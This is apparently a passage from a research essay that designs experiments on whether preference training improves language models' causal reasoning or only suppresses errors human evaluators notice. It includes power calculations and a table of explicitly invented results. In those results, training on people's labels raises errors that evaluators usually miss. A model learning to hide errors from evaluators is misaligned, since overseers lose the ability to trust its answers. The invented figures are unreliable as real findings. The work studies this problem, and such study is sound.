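A probe might find the right answer inside a model even when the model does not give it, as Laubrock's did for negated statements. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether its solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. When asked, the model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. A probe used after only the first written step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier that saw only the text of that step.

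Some of this signal probably reflects the problem's difficulty. When Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe's scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow bell curves. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations. A probe trained on mathematics also did little better than chance on science questions, at 0.54 to 0.55.

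Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors. Shifting the internal state away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. When they had the probe choose among 12 solutions by the 3-billion-parameter model, 62% of its choices were correct, compared with 75% for the most common answer. Asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points. Blending in internal states from correct solutions reduced accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The blending experiment is weak evidence for this, because mixing states from two texts could disrupt a model for many reasons. The results do show that researchers may be able to read an error signal without being able to use it to correct the answer.

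In the causal study, the probe would predict whether the drug helps. The recovery rates must vary from table to table so that neither the type of story nor any single number reveals the answer. The baseline is a classifier given only the text, and the test should use new tables and names. If training elicits an ability the model already had, the probe should often be able to find the answer in the starting model. If training improves reasoning, the probe should be able to do so only after training. If training only changes response bias or suppresses visible errors, the probe's accuracy should change little.

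A further experiment could test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The confounded and lottery versions differ by only a sentence or two, so researchers could copy the model's internal state at those sentences from one version to the other and check whether the answer moves from 66.0% to 55.7%. If it does, the model is using that information. A different result may mean that they copied the wrong layer or disrupted the calculation.

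### Two sets of labels for the same answers

Released checkpoints differ in their training data as well as their training method, so comparing them can't show why preference training has an effect. To find out, researchers would have to train their own models from one SFT model. They would sample several answers from that model for each causal training question and pair correct answers with wrong ones.

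In one arm, a program marks the correct answer in each pair as better, as in the experiment by Hüyük and colleagues. In a second arm, people have one minute to choose between the same two answers, without seeing a solution. A control arm uses an equal number of preferences about unrelated matters, such as the style of emails. All three arms use DPO with the same settings.

Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference between the two causal arms must come from pairs in which people chose the wrong answer. These mistakes make people's labels less consistent and may also favour a particular kind of error. If people choose wrongly in 30% of pairs, a fourth arm could separate these two effects by reversing 30% of the program's labels at random.

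If preference training only suppresses visible errors, training on human labels should reduce noticeable errors but not the others, while training on correct labels should reduce both. If correct labels also remove only the noticeable errors, those errors are probably easier to unlearn. Gains in the control arm would have to come from something general, such as closer attention to the question.

The experiment fails if the SFT model rarely writes a convincing wrong answer, because the two sets of labels will then be almost identical. It also omits pairs in which both answers are wrong, which ordinary preference data would contain. Results can also vary between runs of the same training, and adding test questions doesn't remove that variation. Qu trained every model three times, which is a reasonable minimum.

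### How many questions

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right before training and 65% after. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study that gives the two versions different questions needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

questions per version, according to the formula that Miller gives. If both versions answer the same questions, their results tend to agree, and less of the difference is noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, about 730 questions are enough. Comparing two gains takes more. To detect that noticeable errors fell by 5 points more than hidden ones, the study would need about 1,470 questions of each kind even with this pairing.

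The three stories about one table count as a group, because a model that misreads the table may fail all of them. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It also recommends comparing two sets of answers from the same model, since any difference between them must be noise.

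Sampling several answers per question also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Predictions and an invented set of results

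The table lists what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for a higher score after preference training.

| Measure | Improvement | Elicitation | Response bias | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC from "yes" and "no" probabilities | Rises | Rises, unless already high | Unchanged | Rises for noticeable errors only |
| Three stories about one table | More tables with all three right | More tables with all three right | One story gains, another loses | Gains only where errors are noticeable |
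| Invented names and new graphs | Gain carries over | Gain carries over where the starting model sometimes succeeds | Same shift as elsewhere | Little or no gain |
| Valid solutions in many samples from the starting model | Absent or extremely rare | Present | About as common as after training | About as common as after training |
| Probe for the correct answer | Succeeds only after training | Often succeeds before training | Little change | Little change |
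| Correct labels and people's labels | Both reduce hidden errors | Both reduce hidden errors | Both shift the criterion | Only correct labels reduce hidden errors |

Here are invented results from 1,500 tables, each with three stories. The last three columns show the control arm, the arm with correct labels and the arm with people's labels.

| | Base | SFT | Control | Correct labels | People's labels |
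|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded version correct | 19% | 30% | 31% | 62% | 54% |
| Lottery version correct | 28% | 50% | 49% | 66% | 27% |
| Unrecorded-factor version correct | 7% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 12% |
| All answers: correct | 18% | 30% | 30% | 56% | 31% |
| All answers: wrong, usually noticed | 33% | 40% | 39% | 20% | 15% |
| All answers: wrong, usually missed | 24% | 28% | 29% | 23% | 53% |
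| All answers: unreadable | 25% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| All three versions correct | 1% | 3% | 3% | 31% | 3% |
| New graphs, invented names | 12% | 20% | 20% | 37% | 21% |
| d′ on yes-or-no questions | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Criterion c | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Probe AUROC, before any written reasoning | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises accuracy by 12 points, but a quarter of the base model's answers were unreadable. Among readable answers, accuracy rises only from 24% to 31%, so nearly half of the gain could come from better formatting.

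Training the control model on preferences about unrelated matters moves its criterion from −0.3 to 0.3 and changes almost nothing else. The model answers "no" more often but is no better at judging causal claims.

With people's labels, accuracy rises by 24 points on the confounded version but falls by 23 on the lottery version, so testing only the confounded version would suggest a large improvement. The model has learned to adjust for severity whether or not it should. Evaluators who had heard of confounding preferred answers that adjusted, and few of them noticed when the adjustment was wrong. Total accuracy hardly changes, but noticeable errors fall from 40% to 15% and errors that evaluators usually miss rise from 28% to 53%, as the suppression account predicts.

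Training on correct labels raises accuracy on every version and on new graphs, and the model gets all three stories right for 31% of the tables. DPO can therefore improve this model's answers, so the failure of the other arm must come from its labels. To test whether training only elicited an ability the SFT model already had, the researchers select questions that the model trained on correct labels solves reliably and the SFT model first got wrong. If the SFT model finds a valid solution at least once in 64 new attempts for 85% of these questions, and in 1,024 attempts for 94%, then most of the gain is elicitation, and only the remaining 6% might reflect new ability.

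The probe's poor performance on the SFT model doesn't rule out elicitation. The probe examined the internal state before the model had written anything, whereas the valid solutions in the repeated samples used written steps. The model may be able to reach the answer by writing out steps even if its initial state doesn't encode that answer.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

If neither causal arm changed anything, preference training might be unable to improve causal reasoning, or the experiment might have used too few pairs or too strong a penalty for drift. If both arms improved equally, the people may have judged these answers well. Their success would not extend to harder questions, where they might miss more errors.

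A valid solution that appears once in 1,000 samples from the starting model is also hard to classify. Its presence suggests that training elicited an existing ability. But users would almost never have benefited from that ability, and the rare success might be a lucky combination of steps that the model could not repeat on a similar problem. Drawing more samples would find more such cases but would not settle how to classify them.

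In the arm that uses human labels, hidden errors could fall, but by less than noticeable ones. Evaluators may have caught some of the hidden errors, or reasoning may have really improved, but on the easier questions first. Giving evaluators ten minutes per pair would help distinguish these explanations, unless the extra time also changed which kinds of answers they preferred for reasons unrelated to causation.

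The hardest case to interpret would be a model that gets all the matched stories right but fails on new graphs, even though control questions show that it can do the arithmetic. A student who had passed a statistics course might show the same pattern. The model might have learned to reason about three arrangements of variables, or to recognise three kinds of story and apply the right formula to each, and no number of further questions about the same three graphs would reveal which.
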